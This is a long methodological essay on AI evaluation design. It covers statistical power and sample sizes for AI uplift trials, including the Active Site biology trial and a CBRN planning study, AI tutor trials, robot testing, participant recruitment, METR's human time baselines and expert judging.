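Some critics of the Active Site trial think it studied the wrong people. Trained biologists know what to ask an AI system and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit before novices do. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, more skilled people may have had dangerous help for a long time. Some past attackers also had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and American investigators attributed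 the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence researcher.

The usual answer is that there are far more novices. If one person in a million wanted to commit mass murder, a country of 300 million people would have 300 of them. The same rate among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology would give an expected 0.2. On these rough figures, experts as a group would be the greater danger only if an expert were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

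A ratio that large is possible if novices almost never succeed. The calculation assumes that the two groups are equally likely to want to cause harm, and it ignores people in between, such as those with a bachelor's degree in biology. Still, it shows that the dispute depends heavily on how often novices succeed with and without AI, which was largely guesswork before the trial.

This is Righetti's main defence of studying novices. Researchers had disagreed widely about what novices could do, and the trial gave them a baseline, which they need to interpret later results. If a later trial found that AI raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, that would more than triple a baseline of 6% but would be a modest improvement on one of 60%.

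Righetti also wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now, because the tasks will be harder to design. A novice can follow an established procedure with a known result, but a team of experts might use AI to develop something new, and success is hard to define in advance for work nobody has done before. Research that could itself be misused also needs closer oversight.

Experts also vary more than novices. A biologist three years out of a doctorate and a professor with twenty years of experience in virology are both experts, and in a small trial, chance could easily put most of the stronger experts in the same arm. One proposed solution is to have every expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, with half of them using AI first. This requires fewer experts because each person's results with AI are compared with their own results without it. But the evaluator has to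 design two tasks of equal difficulty instead of one, and what people learn from the first may help them with the second.

The critics are probably right that experts would give the earlier warning, but that is a reason to add expert trials, not to stop studying novices. Doctoral students, whom Active Site mentions as a possible next group, would be a good first choice. They already know how to handle small volumes of liquid, so they wouldn't spend the first days of a trial on that task as Active Site's participants did, and they are easier to recruit than professors.

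## Working out how many people or trials are needed

A study with a well-chosen task can still miss a real effect if it has too few participants. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Before recruiting, researchers usually choose a target power of 80% or 90% and calculate how many participants they need to reach it.

When each participant either succeeds or fails, a standard formula is:

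n per arm = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the success rate the researchers expect in the control arm, and p₂ is the rate they expect with AI. The value of z_α depends on how strict the significance test is. It is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, which can detect only a benefit, and 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test, which can also detect harm. The value of z_β is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

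The formula accounts for chance, which makes the measured difference between two arms larger or smaller than the true one. The typical size of this error is called the standard error. To be significant, the measured difference has to be at least z_α standard errors. The true difference has to exceed that threshold by another z_β standard errors, so that chance seldom brings the measured difference below it. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people.

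### Why Active Site's trial was too small

Hong and colleagues based their plan on simulations of the three core tasks. They assumed that 53% of the control arm would succeed at growing cells, 58.5% at assembling DNA and 42% at producing the virus. They also assumed that people who were good at the first task would tend to be good at the third, which gave 18.8% for all three. For the AI arm they assumed 40.4%. With a one-sided 5% test and 90% power, the formula gives:

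n per arm = 8.56 × (0.153 + 0.241) / 0.0467 ≈ 72

A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 75, the number the team used. Its target of 160 people left room for dropouts.

Only 6.6% of the control arm completed the sequence. At such a low rate, a benefit is easier to describe in odds, the number of successes for each failure. Doubling the odds would raise the completion rate to 12.4%, and tripling them would raise it to 17.5%. The table applies the same test and power to different assumptions, including the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected.

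| Assumption | Without AI | With AI | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 72 |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 115 |
| Median of superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 280 |
| Observed control rate, odds tripled | 6.6% | 17.5% | 150 |
| Observed control rate, odds doubled | 6.6% | 12.4% | 440 |

A trial with 440 people per arm would have needed nearly six times as many participants as the real one. With the invented cost split used earlier ($1,288,000 fixed and $4,000 per person), it would have cost about $4.8 million, not counting the extra laboratories or summers.

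Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% to detect a tripling. Both figures may be too high. Because so few people succeeded, the team replaced its planned test with Fisher's exact test, which is reliable with small counts but usually requires stronger evidence to reach significance.

The pass rate assumed in the plan was close for growing cells (53% assumed, 55% observed) but far too high for the other two tasks. Only 18% of the control arm assembled the DNA, and 12% produced the virus. Such errors compound when the outcome requires passing every task, although here the same able people tended to pass all of them, which kept the combined error smaller. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters in social science also tend to overestimate effects.

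The larger pilots that the team suggests would have helped. In a pilot of 40 people without AI, the completion rate assumed in the plan would have produced seven or eight finishers, while the rate seen in the trial would have produced fewer than three. But finishing could take the full eight weeks, so a pilot of the whole sequence would have taken about as long as the trial.

### Three trials of AI tutors

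Trials in education show how the required number of participants can grow further when people don't use the AI system or when researchers have to assign whole classes to an arm. Education researchers measure effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half of the classrooms used Google's AI tutor in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low followed pupils in remedial mathematics in Tennessee for two years. Some grades practised on the learning platform Khan Academy with its AI tutor, and the others kept their usual lessons, which often included other practice software. In *The Effects of Access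 to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which instructors at a large American university would offer their students an AI tutor.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit assigned to an arm | 48 classrooms in 12 schools | 53 grades in 18 schools | 30 instructors |
| Size | 1,763 pupils | 6,902 results, one per pupil per term | 2,379 students |
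| Effect of being offered the tutor | +0.26 SD | +0.06 SD a year, +0.08 in year two | −0.37 SD within the same course, −0.29 across all courses |
| Use of the tutor | 69% of pupils reached the intended 12 hours | The median pupil sent it messages on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |

For outcomes measured as scores, the formula becomes n per arm = 2(z_α + z_β)² / d², where d is the effect in standard deviations (SD). With a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, detecting an effect of 0.26 SD takes about 230 pupils per arm, and detecting one of 0.06 SD takes about 4,400. Both figures assume the researchers assign pupils individually and have no data on their earlier scores.

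The Tennessee trial also shows how hard it is to isolate what the AI adds. Oreopoulos and Low found gains similar to those expected, based on other research, from the same platform without an AI tutor. Measuring the tutor's contribution would require another arm that used the platform alone. If the tutor accounted for 0.03 SD of the gain, detecting it would require about 17,400 pupils in each of the two arms.

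### When people don't use the AI system

If a share u of the AI arm uses the system and the rest gain nothing, the average effect shrinks to u times its full size. The sample then has to grow by a factor of about 1/u². A trial needs four times as many people if half the AI arm uses the system, and about 44 times as many if 15% does.

Participants may not use an AI system even when time is set aside for it. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues report two trials in which elementary school pupils had dedicated sessions for an AI reading and writing platform. Nearly half of the pupils left to use the platform independently never used it.

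As with Active Site's dropouts, leaving out people who didn't use the system could distort the comparison. In Tennessee, pupils left the remedial sessions once their scores improved, and 40% of the sample had left by the final term. Dropping them would have removed the pupils whom the programme had helped most. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in, and found that excluding them would have widened the AI arm's starting gap behind the control arm from 0.04 SD to 0.09 SD. Keeping them diluted the estimated effect, which for the second year was 0.08 SD for everyone assigned to the programme, compared with 0.14 SD for a full year of taking part. This dilution roughly tripled the number of pupils needed.

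Researchers can estimate the undiluted effect by dividing the measured effect by the share of users. For Sierra Leone, 0.258 divided by 0.69 is 0.37 SD, close to the 0.38 that Google and Fab AI report for completing 12 hours. The 0.38 is probably too high, because this calculation attributes the whole gain to pupils who reached 12 hours, and a pupil with ten hours presumably learned something too. Google and Fab AI also estimate a gain of 0.016 SD per hour, which comes to only 0.19 SD for 12 hours.

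The same division gives a surprisingly large loss for the American university. If the loss of 0.29 SD came entirely from the 15% of students who used the tutor, those students would have lost about 1.9 SD on average, enough to move an average student into the bottom 3%. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that so little use should have produced almost no effect, and notes that about 40% of the users had only one session.

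A tutor could still affect students who never open it, by encouraging them to use other chatbots or leading the instructor to teach differently. The random assignment would capture those effects too. But Liu and colleagues had only 30 instructors, so chance could well explain the result instead.

### When whole classes go into one arm

Pupils in the same class share a teacher, a timetable and each other's company, so their scores are more alike than those of pupils picked at random. If a researcher assigns whole classes to an arm, an unusually good teacher raises the scores of everyone in the class at once. The required sample grows by a factor of:

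1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of pupils per class, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes instead of within them. With 25 pupils per class and a ρ of 0.15, the factor is 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6. A trial that needed 230 pupils per arm would need about 1,060 per arm, or about 42 classes.

Adding pupils to each class helps very little. At this ρ, a class of 25 gives as much information as 5.4 pupils assigned separately, and a class of 50 as much as 6. Researchers therefore need more classes, and for each one they must train another teacher and arrange another timetable.

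The main analysis of the Sierra Leone trial covered 1,423 pupils and had a standard error of 0.115 SD. If Google and Fab AI had assigned the same pupils individually, the standard error would have been roughly 0.053 SD. The trial was about as precise as one that assigned 300 pupils individually. It estimated an effect of 0.258 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, which includes both a trivial gain and a very large one. Even if the true effect equaled the estimate, a repeat of the same size would have only about a 60% chance of a significant result.

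The American university had about 79 students per instructor. Assuming a ρ of 0.15 again, the factor is 12.7, so the 2,379 students count as about 190 independent ones. A trial this size has 80% power only for effects of about 0.41 SD or more, and its estimate has to reach about 0.29 SD to be significant. Comparing instructors within the same or similar courses would improve these figures somewhat. When a small trial can detect only large effects, its significant estimates tend to be exaggerated. The result for all courses was not significant at the usual 5% level.

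Liu and colleagues have reasonable evidence that the tutor didn't improve grades by a large amount. Their figure of −0.37 SD is much weaker evidence that it did serious harm, because the outcome was the final course grade, which a few strict graders in the AI arm could lower noticeably.

Adjusting for earlier scores can recover some of the lost precision. In Sierra Leone, adjusting for each pupil's results before the trial cut the standard error from 0.137 to 0.115, about the same gain as adding 40% more classrooms. It also raised the estimate from 0.216 to 0.258 SD, because pupils in the AI arm had started slightly behind. Only the adjusted estimate was statistically significant.

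*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) uses the same idea for whole classes. It compares each class with earlier results, mostly from supervised paper exams, and then compares the changes between arms. This makes a strict grader or strong students less likely to distort the result. The trial found a gain of 0.32 SD, but even with 19 universities the confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59.

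### How many robot trials?

The two-proportion formula also works for machines. Suppose one AI system puts the moka pot on the stove in 70% of attempts and another does so in 80%. With a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, an evaluator needs about 290 attempts per system to tell them apart:

n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

If an attempt takes two minutes and putting everything back takes three, the 580 attempts occupy one robot for about 48 hours, more than a working week. Comparing ten systems on just this one task would take about 240 hours, or six working weeks.

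With 20 attempts per system, the evaluator would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the difference. Larger differences take far fewer attempts to detect. For example, telling 70% from 90% takes about 60 per system.

Small differences again take many trials to detect when robots are nearly reliable. A robot that fails 2% of the time breaks twice as many things as one that fails 1% of the time, but telling the two robots apart takes about 2,300 attempts with each. At five minutes per attempt, that is nearly 390 hours in total.

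These figures also hold only if every attempt is independent, and the rule for school classes applies to kitchens too. If the evaluator makes 29 attempts in each of ten kitchens, and 15% of the variation lies between kitchens, the factor is 5.2. The 290 attempts then give as much information about kitchens in general as 56 attempts, each in a different kitchen. Repeating a task in the same kitchen adds little expense, but it mostly measures how well the robot does in that kitchen.

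### Ways to manage with fewer

Measuring partial progress can reduce the number of people a trial needs. Detecting a doubling of the odds of success takes about 440 people per arm at the 6.6% control-group success rate for Active Site's core sequence, but only about 150 at the 55% rate for growing cells. Measuring how soon people succeed can help further. For growing cells, the difference in success rates had a P value of 0.059, while the difference in time to success had a P value of 0.02.

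Hong and colleagues also recorded the furthest step each person reached in the four tasks after liquid handling. For each task, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI access helped people get further. But people who get further may still not finish. The AI arm was behind at only one step, completing the DNA task, and nobody working alone could have made a virus without that DNA. Being ahead at 21 of 22 steps is also weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear at every step and a few able ones can raise many of the figures.

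An evaluator can pair the trials by giving both robots identical starting positions and comparing the results position by position. Positions where both succeed or both fail don't help show which robot is better, so the number needed depends on how often the results disagree. Pairing reduces that number only if the robots tend to fail on the same positions, which they often do. For example, if the better robot is the only one to succeed in 15% of positions and the worse robot is the only one to succeed in 5%, the evaluator needs about 150 positions instead of 290.

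The saving can be larger with people, because they differ so much in ability. If each person's scores with and without AI have a correlation of 0.5, the paired design proposed for experts needs a quarter as many people as a study with separate arms. Each person works twice as long, so the total working time falls by half. Pairing suits only skills that a single attempt doesn't improve much, because people may learn from the first task.

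**Stopping early.** In a sequential design, the evaluator checks the results at planned points and stops if the answer is already clear. Each check needs a stricter threshold than a single test would, because an evaluator who checks five times and stops as soon as P falls below 0.05 will find a false effect about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

For the two robots, an evaluator could plan one check at 161 attempts per system and another at 322, and conclude that the robots differ if the P value is below about 0.029 at either check. If the difference is real, the evaluator has a 46% chance of stopping at the first check and would run about 247 attempts per system on average, instead of 290. If there is no difference, the evaluator will usually run all 322, slightly more than 290.

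Stopping a trial early works well for robots because each result arrives before the next attempt begins. It would have saved Active Site much less, because all 153 people started together and most of the money had been spent by the time anyone could have finished. In a continuous trial of the kind METR describes, researchers could stop recruiting as soon as they had an answer.

### Should small studies test significance at all?

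*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports on the ten-person Los Alamos pilot, rejects much of this way of planning. It argues that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies" because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and the outcomes are too hard to measure. It favors a detailed record of where people go wrong, which mistakes they make and how they respond to bad advice from the AI system. It also points out that nobody currently uses these studies to make a simple yes-or-no decision.

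Small studies are good at this kind of discovery. If a problem affects 30% of users, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five people will run into it, and a 97% chance with ten. A trial with hundreds of people could have missed the imaginary red button if it recorded only success or failure.

But variation among people is a reason to recruit more of them. Researchers use random assignment and a large enough sample to avoid mistaking differences in aptitude for an effect of AI. In the pilot, the AI group led three to one on the first attempt, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 16 percentage points in favour of the control group to 73 in favour of AI. Researchers can use careful notes to explain how AI helped one person and confused another, but not to determine which is more common in the wider population.

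The team's rule for sample size is hard to defend. They suggest that the number of people in the group with AI should be about one divided by the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means 100 people. The team reasons that the study should be able to catch a success that happens about 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up isn't the chance of succeeding, and a hundred attempts by one person who learns along the way are quite different from one attempt each by a hundred people. Even if the success rate were 1%, a group of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing no successes. The rule also omits the control group, which is needed to tell whether AI made the difference. The team does add that larger studies are better, other things being equal.

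*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a much stricter significance threshold for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of 0.05, because the results inform AI release decisions and public policy. With a two-sided test at that threshold, Active Site's plan would have needed about 141 people per arm instead of 72, even with its optimistic success rates. One summer in a laboratory already costs $1.9 million, so a rule like this could mean fewer trials, each covering a smaller share of the ways AI might cause harm.

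Under the guidelines, researchers should also report the size of an effect with a confidence interval, not just whether it was statistically significant. This addresses part of the Los Alamos team's complaint, since an interval is useful without a yes-or-no verdict. Researchers still need many participants, because a narrow interval takes as many people as a powerful test.

The number of people or trials should depend on what the study is for. Ten people and a good observer are enough to find out how an AI system misleads beginners, and a significance test on so few people adds very little. A company that wants to say its system gives novices no meaningful help is making a claim about the size of an effect, so it should state beforehand the smallest benefit that would worry it and recruit enough people to rule that benefit out. If it can't recruit that many, it can still publish the confidence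 interval, but it shouldn't describe the lack of a significant result as evidence of safety.

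## Recruiting participants, comparison workers and expert judges

A study may need 150 people per arm to have enough statistical power, and researchers have to recruit them. Many studies also need skilled workers to provide a human baseline, or expert judges when no instrument or program can score the results.

### Stand-ins for attackers and lawyers

Evaluators cannot recruit a sample of people who are planning an attack. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners dealt at least partly with deliberate misuse, and researchers running such studies recruit students, professionals or specialists instead. These participants have different motives and constraints from attackers. A student earning $20 an hour stops working when the session ends, whereas a determined attacker might keep trying for months, so a study of students could underestimate what attackers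 can do. It could also overestimate their abilities, because participants work with staff nearby and don't have to hide from the police.

Practising lawyers are reachable but expensive. A study that needs 40 people for five hours each would pay lawyers $80,000 at an assumed $400 an hour, compared with $5,000 for law students at $25 an hour.

Using students distorts the result if AI helps them more or less than it helps lawyers. In an invented example, a student takes ten hours to draft a contract without AI and six with it, while an experienced lawyer takes five hours without AI and four with it. A study of students would find a saving of 40%, twice the lawyers' 20%. It could also understate the lawyers' saving, since a lawyer may immediately notice a false citation that takes a student an hour to find. Recruiting more students won't reduce this error. Adding ten lawyers would cost $20,000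 and might at least show whether the students' result is too high or too low.

Most of the 16 studies recruited participants through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach, so their samples consisted of people who were easy to reach. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against relying heavily on such samples, and on people from rich, educated, Western countries. It recommends that researchers state which people, tasks and AI systems a result is meant to cover. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't make the sample more representative.

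### Differing skill with AI

Two people of equal ability can get very different results from the same chatbot, depending on how they phrase their requests and whether they notice a wrong answer. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice with AI would probably benefit little from it but might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

This makes the measured effect depend on who takes part. Suppose 20% of people can do a task without AI. With AI, 50% of skilled users succeed but only 25% of unskilled ones. If four fifths of the participants are skilled users, the success rate in the AI arm will be 45%, and a study needs about 51 people per arm to detect the difference with 80% power. If one fifth are skilled, the rate will be 30%, and the study needs about 290 per arm.

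Practitioners suggested measuring people's skill with AI before the study, balancing it across the arms, training everyone, or adjusting for it in the analysis. Balancing stops one arm from getting more of the skilled users, but skill still varies within each arm. Admitting only skilled users gives a larger effect, so the study needs a smaller sample, but it also means turning away more applicants. Training narrows the skill gap somewhat, though Active Site's four-hour course was much less than six months of practice.

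The most experienced AI users may be the hardest to recruit, because some software developers now refuse to work without AI. A pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided this problem by giving every participant one of two AI models, but this design compares the models only with each other, not with working without AI.

### From 7,000 invitations to 527 participants

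Amazon's uplift study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026), shows how many people a team may have to approach. It tested whether a pre-release model helped people with little scientific training plan an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants wrote plans, and nobody carried out any part of them.

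Gupta and colleagues set limits on participants' training in each field. For the chemical part, participants needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have completed a major or minor in it. The nuclear part had no minimum. The team excluded people below the minimum because they could hardly act on technical advice, and people above the maximum because they could plan an attack without AI.

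They also argue that including experts would inflate the measured effect. This isn't convincing, because if every group had the same share of experts, their existing knowledge would raise every group's average without changing the differences between groups. A better reason to exclude them is that AI companies' safety policies mostly concern whether a model enables people who couldn't otherwise pose a threat.

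Limits at both ends exclude a lot of people:

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | over 7,000 | 100% |
| Registered | over 2,000 | about 29% |
| Usable participants | 527 | about 7.5% |

The team sent about 13 invitations and processed nearly four registrations for each usable participant. Sending invitations took little work because they went out through professors, university mailing lists and social media. Vetting took more work because registrants answered questions about their age, citizenship, affiliations, coursework and experience with AI, and staff then checked each registrant by hand. If each check took 15 minutes, 2,000 checks would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person.

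The published figures don't separate people who were ineligible from people who lost interest or failed to turn up. Another team would want to know the difference, because better-targeted invitations would reduce the number of ineligible people, while higher pay or shorter sessions might keep more of the eligible ones.

The team divided participants into three groups and tried to give each a similar mix of experience with AI.

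| Group | First day (6 hours) | Second day (4 hours) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control only | Wrote a plan with ordinary internet search | Did not return | 178 |
| AI only | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not return | 175 |
| Crossover | Wrote a plan with ordinary internet search | Revised it with the model | 178 |

These groups add up to 531 people, four more than the 527 given elsewhere in the paper. Each facilitator looked after 5 to 15 participants, so the first day alone required roughly 35 to 106 facilitator shifts.

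The crossover group was a good use of scarce recruits. Its first-day plans counted towards the control group, which gave 356 plans written without AI to compare with 175 written with it. Its second-day plans showed whether people could use AI to improve a plan they already had. But nobody revised a plan without AI, so any improvement on the second day could have come partly from the four extra hours of work. The team could have measured this effect without recruiting anyone new by asking the control group to return for a second day and revise their plans without AI, which would have added 712 hours of participants' time.

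Of the four fields, the model gave material help only in the radiological one, by the study's criteria. A retest after Amazon added safeguards no longer found this help.

### Recruiting online

Researchers can avoid much of this work by using an online panel, a company that keeps a list of people who answer surveys or do short tasks for pay. But the researchers can't see who is answering, or whether the answers come from a person at all.

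Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed people on an online panel for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), and about a third said they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. People may be reluctant to admit this, so the true share could be higher. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an AI respondent that answered whole surveys by itself. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the trick questions that researchers use to catch bots and careless people. The experiment did not measure how many bots are already on survey panels.

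Hidden AI use by the control arm harms an uplift study more than random noise does, because it biases the measured effect toward zero. If a third of the control arm secretly uses AI and gets the full benefit, the measured difference between the arms shrinks by a third, and the study needs 2.25 times as many people to keep the same statistical power.

Screening can remove some of these people, but researchers then have to replace them. The online study mentioned earlier had a budget of $9,000 to $11,250 for 750 people. If a perfect screen rejected one person in three, the researchers would need to recruit 1,125 people. If they also had to pay those they rejected, the total would be between $13,500 and $16,900.

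No such screen exists. Attention checks cost almost nothing, but they evidently no longer stop a well-built bot. A ten-minute video call with each of the 1,125 people would work better and add about $5,600, assuming staff are paid $30 an hour, but it wouldn't stop a real person from using a chatbot afterward. Supervising people while they work would prevent that, but it would also eliminate most of the savings from using the panel.

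### Paying people to do the AI system's tasks

Comparison workers have to be good at the job and do all of it. METR's time horizons, for example, depend directly on how long people take to complete tasks. An AI system's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would take on tasks that METR expects the system to complete half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the system itself takes.

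To collect the human times for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average in which one very slow attempt counts for less. It then fits a curve relating the AI system's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%.

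Testing the AI system involves about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day, but repairs and checks extend this to a week or two. A person needs most of a working week to attempt a single 32-hour task.

In *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity estimates the cost of timing people on 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. With two people per task, the work would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. That is over $310 an hour, which is high even for a specialist. Failed attempts may explain part of this. If only half the attempts succeed and the failed ones take just as long, getting two successful times per task takes 6,400 hours, and the rate falls to about $156 an hour.

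Long tasks are also harder to staff. A working engineer can fit a two-hour task into an evening, but a 32-hour task means taking a week off or spreading the work over a month of weekends.

METR has therefore measured how long people take on only a few of the long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which METR released in January, expanded the set to 228 tasks. Of the 31 that take eight hours or more, only 5 had measured human times, and the other 26 had estimates. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 soon afterwards, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributes the noise in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* to the set having few very long tasks and to METR often guessing how long they take people. Cotra adds that the model could already do nearly everything in the set. By May, METR was warning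 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, though these times are again estimates. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

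At that rate, the tasks needed to test the best AI systems become about ten times as long each year. An evaluator using 40-hour tasks would need 400-hour tasks a year later, each of which is ten weeks of full-time work. Two successful attempts at each of 50 such tasks would take 40,000 hours. Even with unlimited money, an evaluator who started measuring today would not know how long the tasks take people until the next generation of AI systems was out.

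### How much do errors in the human times matter?

Errors in the estimates of human times affect METR's time horizons much more than the horizons' rate of growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's workers were collectively faster or slower than typical professionals by about as much as individual workers differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then really be about 5 hours or about 28.

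METR's average also leaves out failed attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. Someone who gives up after ten hours would have needed more than ten hours to finish. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

METR thinks its human times are probably too long because its workers start each task without context, whereas someone doing similar work every day would already know the code and the people involved. The times may be too long for an experienced insider and still too short for a typical outside contractor, so a human baseline means little unless the evaluator says which kind of worker the AI system is being compared with.

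An evaluator who only wants to know how fast AI systems are improving can probably use estimated times. A possible exception is that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger workers, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they should and could also change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this. An evaluator who wants to claim that a particular system can do a week of an engineer's work needs engineers to have done that week of work.

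### Reusing work that somebody has already done

Some evaluators save workers' time by using finished work. For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed and sold, in fields such as design, animation and architecture. The projects took more than 6,000 hours in total. Each AI system receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its result is at least as good as the professional's.

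When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI system met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

Clients had accepted the finished projects, so the sample excludes any that a freelancer botched or abandoned. Because of this selection effect, the AI system is compared with freelancers' successes, and a score of 2.5% doesn't mean that the average freelancer would beat it on the other 97.5% of projects.

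The saving also applies only to the human baseline. In the cost formula given at the start, reusing finished projects lowers F, the fixed cost, but c stays high because judges have to review every new AI system's work. If three judges each spend half an hour on each of the 240 results, judging takes 360 hours per system. Judging probably gets slower as AI systems improve, because a judge can reject a broken file in a minute but has to compare a competent design closely with the original.

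Organisations can also test AI systems on their own staff's everyday work. The research group Epoch AI uses jobs its employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds the results to the standard it expects of employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) concede in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this takes more effort than most benchmarks. The best models scored 65% on average in October. A month later, none of the six models tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met the employee standard.

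Here the human baseline costs almost nothing, and the people who set the standard know the job well. But they may judge the AI strictly because it could replace them, and the results cover only one organisation's work.

### Expert judges

For many results, the only available judges are people who already have little time to spare. In its November update, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations and had its own researchers score them, which took time the researchers could have spent designing evaluations themselves. Newsroom America reports that they considered none of the designs useful.

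Amazon's study required judging on a much larger scale. Participants in the crossover group wrote two plans each and those in the other groups wrote one, which comes to 709 plans based on the paper's table. Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism, organised crime or security operations rated each plan independently. If the two experts of either kind disagreed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on a probability estimate, a third expert of that kind also rated the plan. Each plan therefore needed four to six ratings, for a total of roughly 2,800 to 4,300.

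Technical experts scored every part of a plan for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, then assessed the plan as a whole. If each rating took an hour, the judges would have worked 2,800 to 4,300 hours, compared with about 3,900 hours of scheduled sessions for participants. At an assumed $100 an hour for experts and $20 for participants, judging would have cost $280,000 to $430,000 and paying participants $78,000.

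The paper gives the number of experts as 67, but it lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, a total of 78. The team probably counted some people twice, since according to the paper the 11 technical experts for the radiological part were largely the same people as the 11 for the nuclear part. If all 11 were the same, the total is exactly 67. Each expert would then have rated 42 to 63 plans on average, which is more than a week of full-time work at an hour per plan.

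Judging also limits how much a team can improve its experimental design. Bringing the control group back for a second day would have required no new recruits, but judges would have had to provide another 700 to 1,100 ratings for the group's 178 revised plans.

The judges didn't know which plans had involved AI. Facilitators removed phrases such as "the LLM told me", and the plans were checked again before the judges received them. An experienced judge might still have recognised a chatbot's style, and a judge who expected AI to help could then have scored those plans higher.

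A more serious limit is that the experts were predicting whether plans would work, and nobody could safely check their predictions. Virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would complete the core tasks in Active Site's trial, which gives some reason for caution. Such errors matter most for claims about how likely an attack is to succeed. They matter less for comparisons between groups, because the same experts judged every group, but a fluent and complete plan could still impress an expert without being any easier to carry out.

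Calling in a third judge only after a disagreement is sensible, because a third expert seldom changes the average much when two already agree. Using three judges of each kind for every plan would have required all 4,300 ratings. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do the initial scoring for experts to check, provided researchers first compare the systems' scores with those of experts working alone. That comparison would also need expert judges.

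## Paying participants and keeping the two groups apart

Pay has to attract participants, keep them until the end of the study, and motivate them to work as hard as the people they stand in for. It also must not be so large, or come with such conditions, that participants feel unable to leave. Evaluators can pay by the hour, add a bonus for finishing, or offer a prize for success.

### Hourly pay, completion bonuses and prizes

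Hourly pay attracts people because they know what they will earn. Participants who fail earn as much as those who succeed, so they have little reason to cheat, but they also have little reason to hurry. METR faced this problem when it measured how AI affects the speed of software developers. It paid developers $150 an hour, according to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR considered adding a bonus for each finished task but decided against it because developers might have split their work into smaller tasks or handed in worse code.

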